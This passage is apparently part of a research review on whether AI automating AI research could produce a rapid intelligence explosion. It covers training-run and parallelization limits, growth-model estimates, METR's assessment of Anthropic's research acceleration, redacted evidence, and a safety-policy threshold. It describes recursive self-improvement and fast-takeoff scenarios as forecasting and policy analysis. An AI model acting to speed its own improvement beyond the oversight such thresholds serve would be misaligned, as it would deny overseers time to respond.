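These estimates assume that companies shorten their runs gradually as progress speeds up. Forethought also tried a simple spreadsheet model in which full automation arrives while runs are still long and software is already improving about ten times as fast as today. It gives the number of months until capability becomes infinite:

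| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Having to retrain models makes an intelligence explosion take two to three and a half times as long. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to take less than ten months unless training runs have already shortened to about a month or improvements that need no retraining are large. The AI Futures Project's model also gave a slower explosion when the project added training runs to it in August 2026.

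The spreadsheet may still understate the delay. In it, the company keeps training an existing model, so each improvement in methods helps immediately. A company that had to train a new model from scratch would gain nothing until the new model had nearly caught up with the old one. The spreadsheet also has no minimum training time, which is why its explosions can reach infinity.

It seems very likely that training can't be shortened below some minimum time. Training adjusts a network's numbers over and over, and each adjustment starts from the result of the one before. More chips let a company process more data for each adjustment, but they can't make all the adjustments at once. Forethought assumes that a company can spread training across its chips well enough to halve the time whenever the computation halves, and warns that retraining could cause a much longer delay if the company can't.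 Efficiency gains used to shorten training also can't be used to make the model more capable. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how far companies could take these gains.

### Improvements that don't need a new training run

Some rounds are much shorter. In Ord's examples, a round takes decades if it needs a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology, months if it improves pretraining, and seconds if it changes the tools and instructions around a model. More efficient inference also takes effect as soon as a company installs it.

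These faster improvements can be valuable. Forethought's report cites an analysis of techniques that developers apply after pretraining, such as better prompts and tools. In particular areas, a single technique often let a model outperform one trained with five times as much computation. According to the report, post-training was still far shorter than pretraining in early 2025, but it was getting longer and more important.

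The fastest rounds change only a small part of the system, such as the AI's tools. These rounds could be short enough for a singularity, but Ord expects that an AI which kept redesigning its own tools would find some improvements and then run out, unless something also improved the underlying model. Full training runs might keep raising capability for much longer, but they can't become arbitrarily short.

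While a company trained its next model, it could give the current one better tools, train it further on research problems and run more copies of it. The improved copies would then find better methods for the full training run after that. Improvements would therefore feed back into research during the three months between full runs, so measuring only the time between major models would make the loop look slower than it is. Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

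### Research steps that can't happen at the same time

Parts of research other than training also take time, no matter how many workers a company has. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) imagines a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

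In the usual growth equation, if λ is 0.3, ten billion times as many researchers would make progress 1,000 times as fast. Trammell thinks this is implausible and adds a limit on how many researchers a field can use productively at one time. Research then depends on the number of researchers or on this limit, whichever is lower.

Part of the limit comes from experiments that depend on earlier results. Suppose a project needs ten experiments in a row, each taking a week to run and a week to think about. People would finish in 20 weeks. AI researchers who think 30 times as fast would still need ten weeks for the experiments, plus a little over two days for the thinking, so they would finish less than twice as fast. Extra chips would ease a shortage of experimental compute by letting the company run many such projects at once, but each project would still take over ten weeks unless the experiments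 ran faster.

A company also could not avoid the sequence by testing every possible model at once. Trammell points out that even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) models to test.

Coordination accounts for the rest of the limit. Copies of one model share blind spots and may duplicate one another's work, but they can exchange code and experiment records without years of education. Trammell therefore expects the limit to rise sharply when AI takes over from people. Better coordination technology can raise it further, and he gives Anthropic's teams of AI agents as an example.

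What happens after the jump depends on how quickly the limit keeps rising:

- If it rises as fast as the automated workforce grows, the usual condition still applies, and progress accelerates when r is above 1.
- If it rises more slowly but still fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, progress accelerates less.
- If it rises only fast enough to offset that difficulty, software keeps doubling at regular intervals, though these may be much shorter than before.

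With the r of 1.39 from Chan and colleagues' example, the growth equation implies that progress would accelerate only if the number of researchers a company can use productively rose by about 65% with each doubling of software, while the workforce itself doubled.

There is hardly any evidence about how fast this limit rises. Trammell believes that a shortage of researchers usually mattered more in the past, so historical data provide little evidence about the limit. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed period to see when adding more agents stops helping. He also stresses that the limit might not delay an explosion at all, because it applies to the number of researchers rather than their ability. AI with better research taste might need only three experiments in a row where people need ten.

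### Years of progress in months

A minimum generation time would slow a takeoff most when the smooth equation predicts an extremely fast one. Suppose full automation immediately makes software progress eight times as fast, which is Forethought's median, and r is 1.39. Suppose also that each new AI takes three months to train, that it uses only the methods known when training began, and that nothing else improves the AI researchers in the meantime. The growth equation then gives these times for researchers to find methods 512 times as good as those they started with:

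| Exponents | Improvements take effect at once | Three-month training runs |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | about 2 months | about 15 months |
| λ = 0.5, β = 0.36 | about 3.5 months | about 10 months |

At today's pace, the same improvement would take about 40 months. If training runs never got shorter, an explosion that would otherwise last a few months would last about a year, which is still roughly three or four times today's pace. Shorter runs or improvements between runs would reduce the delay.

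Ord thinks it particularly likely that each round has a minimum length. In that case, he suggests, growth might speed up while automation shortens the rounds. Once they reach the minimum, software might keep improving by a constant percentage per round, which would give steady exponential growth at a much higher rate. Growth would eventually slow as software approached its limits.

The steady stage could be the most dramatic. If software doubled every two weeks instead of every 4.5 months, each year would bring roughly ten years of progress at today's pace and improve software by nearly eight orders of magnitude. Forethought estimates the total room for improvement at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, so software might approach its limits within a year or two.

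Each new model would also be a bigger step. In the 15-month example, methods improve about 3.5-fold on average between the start of one run and the next, compared with about 1.6-fold in three months at today's pace. The company has only about five new models to learn from in that example.

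## What measurements inside AI companies show

Generation times, returns to research and the value of extra chips are hard to measure from outside an AI company. Anthropic gave outsiders access in the summer of 2026, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company has probably been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as before.

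### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's fuller list of what it studied, which includes measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's own analyses of AI speed-ups and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. But METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

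METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast AECI scores have risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025.

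| Estimate | Pace relative to March 2024–October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The score now rises about 29 points a year, up from about 15, according to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026). Because the index roughly tracks the logarithm of effective compute, doubling its pace more than doubles the yearly growth in effective compute. In Epoch's own index, doubling training compute is worth about 4.5 points. If Anthropic's points are worth the same, effective compute went from growing about tenfold a year to growing nearly 90-fold.

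METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Either way, the lower figure is a reason not to treat 1.9 as the pace of the whole industry.

The scores also cover only well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how they relate to broader abilities. Anthropic's models are nearing the maximum score on more and more of these benchmarks. METR's later capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

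METR guesses that AI causes most of the present acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It thinks other factors probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. People were still heavily involved during the doubling, because AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

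Readers cannot check much of this evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. This information would help most in estimating r or the elasticity of substitution. Halfway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

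METR's confidence that Anthropic has sped up by a factor of about two, and that AI is the main reason, depends partly on evidence that outsiders can't check. The published scores alone support only the conclusion that Anthropic has sped up by an amount that could be small or large.

### The factor of two in Anthropic's safety policy

According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a doubled pace is also part of the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if the acceleration plausibly comes from automated research rather than from more compute or other inputs.

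In its August 2026 public risk report, Anthropic stated that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and although Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

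METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. None of these methods is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so "not yet by a factor of 2" gave the public a misleading impression of how far away the threshold was. In early November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

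The evidence was much thinner earlier in the year. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were coarse. METR also criticised the report for overlooking that AI could substantially accelerate research before automating all of it. By autumn, METR believed AI was accelerating research in this way.

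### What the companies count

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites this as evidence that AI is already dramatically speeding up AI progress. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

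Claude's 26% share of the work does not measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did its share instantly and people did the other 74% no faster than before, research that needs both in fixed proportions would go 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. For a larger speed-up, AI would have to help with the work that people lead, or people would have to make better use of the time they save. The 26% figure therefore can't be used to confirm or refute METR's estimate.

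In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they received in October without help, compared with 23% in March. Task length is the time a person would need. Results varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

The time saved depends on how long it takes to check the agent's work. Suppose a researcher hands over ten three-hour tasks and spends half an hour checking each result. If the agent completes 46% of them and the researcher has to do the rest, the batch takes about 21 hours instead of 30, which is 1.4 times as fast. At March's success rate, it would have been only 1.07 times as fast. Success rates also depend on which tasks researchers hand over, and researchers may try harder ones as the agents improve.

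Anthropic published several other measurements in June. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude succeeded at 76% of the company's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May, an increase of 50 percentage points in six months. In a test of making training code run faster, the best result rose from about three times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. That is a large improvement on one well-defined problem, but a company would train models 52 times as fast only if all its training code had as much room for improvement.

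The best-known figure is that Anthropic's engineers now merge eight times as much code per day as they did between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity in *When AI builds itself*. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate the true gain.

Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. If the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1, a researcher who produces eight times as much code becomes 8^0.5, or 2.83, times as productive. That multiplier stays between 2.75 and 2.91 for any elasticity from 0.5 to 2.

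The eightfold rise in code output is evidence about bottlenecks. If coding and other work were useful only in fixed proportions, researchers would have moved their time to the other work, and code output could at most have doubled. If the elasticity of substitution between the two were 0.3, an eightfold rise would require AI to make coding about 114 times as fast, and researchers would now spend only 3.5% of their time on it. Kwa finds this implausible and concludes that the elasticity is at least 0.5.

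More productive researchers still need chips for experiments. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Researchers who are 2.83 times as productive then make research 1.77 times as fast. And if better software supplied only half of overall progress before, with bigger training runs supplying the other half, overall progress would be about 1.4 times as fast:

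| What increases | Factor |
|---|---|
| Code merged per day | 8 |
| Researchers' productivity | 2.83 |
| Speed of software research | 1.77 |
| Speed of overall progress | 1.4 |

Even some of the eightfold increase is probably padding. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, though the estimate is imprecise. Correcting for this would reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. If AI also helps less with important code than with trivial code, researchers would be about twice as productive. People may also write code that is barely useful, or write more code because they enjoy it. Kwa's central estimate is a 2.5-fold increase, which would be higher if AI also helped with tasks other than coding.

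### How much faster researchers must be

Cotra estimates how much labour would have to increase to explain METR's doubled pace. If software and training compute each supplied half of the old pace, software progress has to triple for the total to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. If labour and experimental compute matter about equally, labour has to increase by the square of the software speedup, or four to nine times.

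The figure must also rise over time. Faster research uses up easy discoveries sooner, so keeping software progress at 2.5 times its old pace requires research effort to grow about 2.5 times as fast as before. If doubling every 9.7 months used to be enough, effort now has to double about every four months, much faster than companies can hire. Cotra estimates that after several months of this, AI must make Anthropic's researchers roughly ten times as productive. Each researcher would do ten days' thinking, reading and typing in a day, which is more useful than having ten times as many researchers.

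Cotra notes that informal reports from Anthropic staff give a similar figure of about twelve. But staff are poor judges of their own productivity. In the METR trial that Kwa cites, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers had little experience with AI and much weaker models, so the same error is unlikely now. Still, the reports don't add much confidence in the figure. In April, when Anthropic employees were reporting a fourfold gain, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that their labour had really sped up fourfold.

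A tenfold gain in November is also hard to reconcile with Kwa's figure of 2.5 in July. AI may have helped much more by autumn, or extra chips may account for part of the gain. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would want to give them more compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is different from compute for experiments.

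Under Greenblatt's formula, labour alone would need to increase about fivefold to make software research 2.5 times as fast. If experimental compute grew by the same factor as labour, each would need to increase only 2.5-fold, in line with Kwa's estimate. Labour would then account for 55% of the gain. Applying that share to METR's 80% gives 44%, and Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half. Outsiders don't know how fast Anthropic's experimental compute has grown, so equal growth in compute and labour remains a hypothesis, but it fits the evidence at least as well as a tenfold gain in productivity.

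### Telling a one-off speed-up from a self-sustaining one

Three kinds of change can look like acceleration on a chart of the capability index against time. The release of an unusually large model makes the score jump, after which it rises at the old rate. A one-off speed-up in research makes the line steeper but still straight. In a self-sustaining acceleration, the line keeps getting steeper even though chips and human staff grow no faster than before.

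If AI goes from leading a quarter of the research to leading nearly all of it, progress will speed up during the change, but it could slow down again afterward if r is below 1. Accelerating progress is therefore not enough by itself to show that a fast takeoff is coming. The clearest evidence would be a pace that kept rising after AI had taken over nearly all the research, or in a part of the company whose compute and staff had stayed fixed. Waiting for that evidence would leave little time to respond.

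Even a clear acceleration takes time to recognise. Suppose the index now rises 29 points a year. After six months, a straight line would have added 14.5 points, and a curve whose slope doubles every year would have added about 17. That difference is under three points, and the scores of what dprkay takes to be two versions of the same model already differ by 1.6 or 1.7. After a year, the gains would be 29 and 42 points, which would be much easier to tell apart. Epoch AI compared straight lines and accelerating curves by how well each predicted data not used to fit them, which is a good way to avoid mistaking noise for acceleration.

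METR's data cover only about a year after the break, and several trend shapes fit them. Mowshowitz says the data from public models alone could be read as a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its larger and more capable line of models. METR's newer data from internal models rule out a jump followed by a return to the old pace. But dprkay found that a jump combined with a line 1.63 times as steep also fits quite well.

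Another possible explanation is that large-scale reinforcement learning sped up progress at Anthropic, as it had at OpenAI a year earlier. In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and coding agents were still too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled only in late 2025, and neither company has sped up twice.

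Nostalgebraist's explanation would account for the timing, and METR also thinks factors other than AI contributed in late 2025. It would also help explain why the acceleration is smaller when METR includes all developers. It conflicts with METR's view that AI is responsible for most of the acceleration today, but Anthropic redacted the evidence for that view. A second doubling at either company, when no new training method had appeared, would be strong evidence against nostalgebraist's explanation.

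### If the acceleration compounds

Cotra argues that better AI will speed up researchers further, and that naively extrapolating this compounding gives superintelligence within a year, sooner than the AI 2027 team projected. If the pace of progress took a year to double, and each further doubling requires the same amount of progress, then each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's example, and all the remaining doublings fit into one more year.

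METR's published data don't establish that AI progress has begun to compound. The main estimate compares the average pace before October 2025 with the average pace afterwards, but compounding requires the pace to have kept rising during the past year. If AI's contribution grew over that year while the overall pace stayed the same, other causes must have contributed less. AI could be becoming more useful in that case, but overall progress would not be compounding.

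The self-reports also allow a rough check of the feedback loop's strength. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that each point on the capability index must raise research effort by about 15% if r is 1. The self-reports suggest that by autumn AI made researchers twelve times as productive. If it contributed almost nothing 29 points earlier, productivity rose by about 9% per point, close to what Cunningham and colleagues found for an earlier period. Between March, when staff reported a fourfold gain, and autumn, the rise was about 6% per point, so the self-reports don't show the gain per point increasing. If chips matter as much as labour, total research effort rose by only about 4% per point over the full 29 points.

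These figures assume that Anthropic's index has the same scale as Epoch's. They would be high enough for self-sustaining acceleration only if r were well above 1. At the highest published estimate of r, 1.89, this requires about 8% per point. The self-reports would put the loop just over that threshold if labour were the only input that mattered.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that the report convinced him that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought. It also raised his estimate of the chance that progress would then keep accelerating, though by less. He had underestimated how much improvements in AI increase research labour, but he learned less about how much that labour helps when compute is limited.

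The evidence so far counts against a severe compute bottleneck, but not against a milder one. Under the formula from the discussion of experimental compute, ten times the labour makes research 1.8 times as fast if the elasticity between labour and compute is 0.5, 2.4 times as fast if it is 0.7, and 3.2 times as fast if it is 1. Cotra's estimate that software progress is two to three times as fast therefore counts against an elasticity of 0.5, at which even unlimited labour could no more than double the speed. The estimate is compatible with 0.7, which limits the speed-up to fivefold, and with 1, which sets no limit. The data don't yet show whether a shortage of chips is about to slow a takeoff.

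In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) expects very rapid progress but argues that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He thinks that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

Naam saw no sign of runaway acceleration when he wrote in September. METR's assessment has weakened that part of his case, since even its lower estimates show Anthropic speeding up. The calculation above also suggests that the loop needs to be about two to four times stronger, rather than five to ten. Yet Cotra agrees with Naam that a constant pace requires ever more labour, so a doubling does not refute his claim that progress won't run away. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could prove him wrong.

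People closer to the research have also forecast badly. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's estimate is too uncertain to rule out 1.3, but its central figure is far higher.

### What mathematics suggests about AI research

Patel's argument depends less on measurements of research speed. Early in 2026 he thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to match or surpass the best experts in every field by 2030.

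Mathematics changed his mind. In 2023 language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By autumn 2026 one had taken 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Models do this largely through great persistence and by connecting ideas from different fields. Ord has objected that there is little evidence they can ask powerful questions or discover new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that they solved a Millennium problem without those abilities.

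He thinks the missing ability matters even less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand why a conjecture is true, so a brute-force proof may teach them little. AI companies mostly want a training method that works, and they can test one by experiment. Patel's example is the transformer. Researchers were already using attention, its central mechanism, before the 2017 paper, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that someone could have combined the existing ideas two years earlier. If so, even a new architecture might come from combining known ideas.

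The comparison is imperfect because a computer can check a proof with little compute, while a training method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and testing it at that scale takes many chips. Patel's argument is strongest for ideas that researchers can test at small scale.

It also implies that AI should already be speeding up discoveries in other fields where results are easy to check. In August, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) used public records to look for changes in the pace of discovery, treating January 2026 as a possible turning point. METR found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, some acceleration in mathematics and no clear acceleration in optimisation.

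Reported vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, software that encrypts internet traffic, rose from 6 in all of 2025 to 39 by early August 2026. Those in Microsoft products were on course to reach about 2.5 times the previous year's total. Vulnerabilities that attackers were known to have exploited rose much less, though reports of exploitation can take months or years to follow. In mathematics, the number of new combinatorics papers posted each month roughly doubled between January and July, though this measures output better than discovery. In August, METR's evidence that AI had sped up the solution of important problems was still weak, but it has since become much stronger. AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which Patel mentions, and in November 2026 it solved a second Millennium problem, the Riemann hypothesis.

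The optimisation result is the most worrying for Patel, because optimisation resembles AI research most closely. METR tracked seven problems, including competitions to train a small language model or an image classifier as fast as possible. AI had set records in both, cutting the image-classification time by about 23%, but these gains were not unusually large compared with past ones. The chess program Stockfish had kept improving at about its usual rate since 2013, with almost no recorded help from language models. METR called the lack of acceleration a puzzle, because researchers had reported in January that a simple model could improve on the best known solutions to five optimisation problems very cheaply.

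One of the seven series, the exponent of matrix multiplication, has since changed completely. The exponent describes how the number of operations needed to multiply two large grids of numbers grows with their size. Six improvements since 2010 had lowered the best known value by only 0.0024, to 2.3713. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 2.25, as Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). The proof combines a faster method, which the company had published in October, with a demonstration that no method can do better. The faster method alone lowered the record by about 50 times as much as the previous six improvements combined. This strongly supports Patel's claim that AI can break through in a verifiable field where progress had nearly stopped. It is weaker evidence about training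 costs, because a better exponent for enormous matrices need not speed up multiplication of the matrices inside a neural network.

METR suggests several reasons why optimisation might have lagged. People have spent heavily on using AI to find vulnerabilities, and AI may be better at this than at optimisation. AI companies may also be keeping their discoveries secret, though they have disclosed a few gains. For example, a Google DeepMind system cut the training time of the company's Gemini model by 1%, and OpenAI's models became 15% more efficient at generating text. Anthropic has limited how much its public models help with building frontier AI, so outsiders competing in training contests may have worse AI assistance than the company's own researchers.

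Secrecy could explain why public optimisation records barely changed while progress inside Anthropic doubled, but it also makes that explanation hard to test. OpenAI's published pretraining losses fall much faster in 2026, though much of that may come from two years of delayed improvements.
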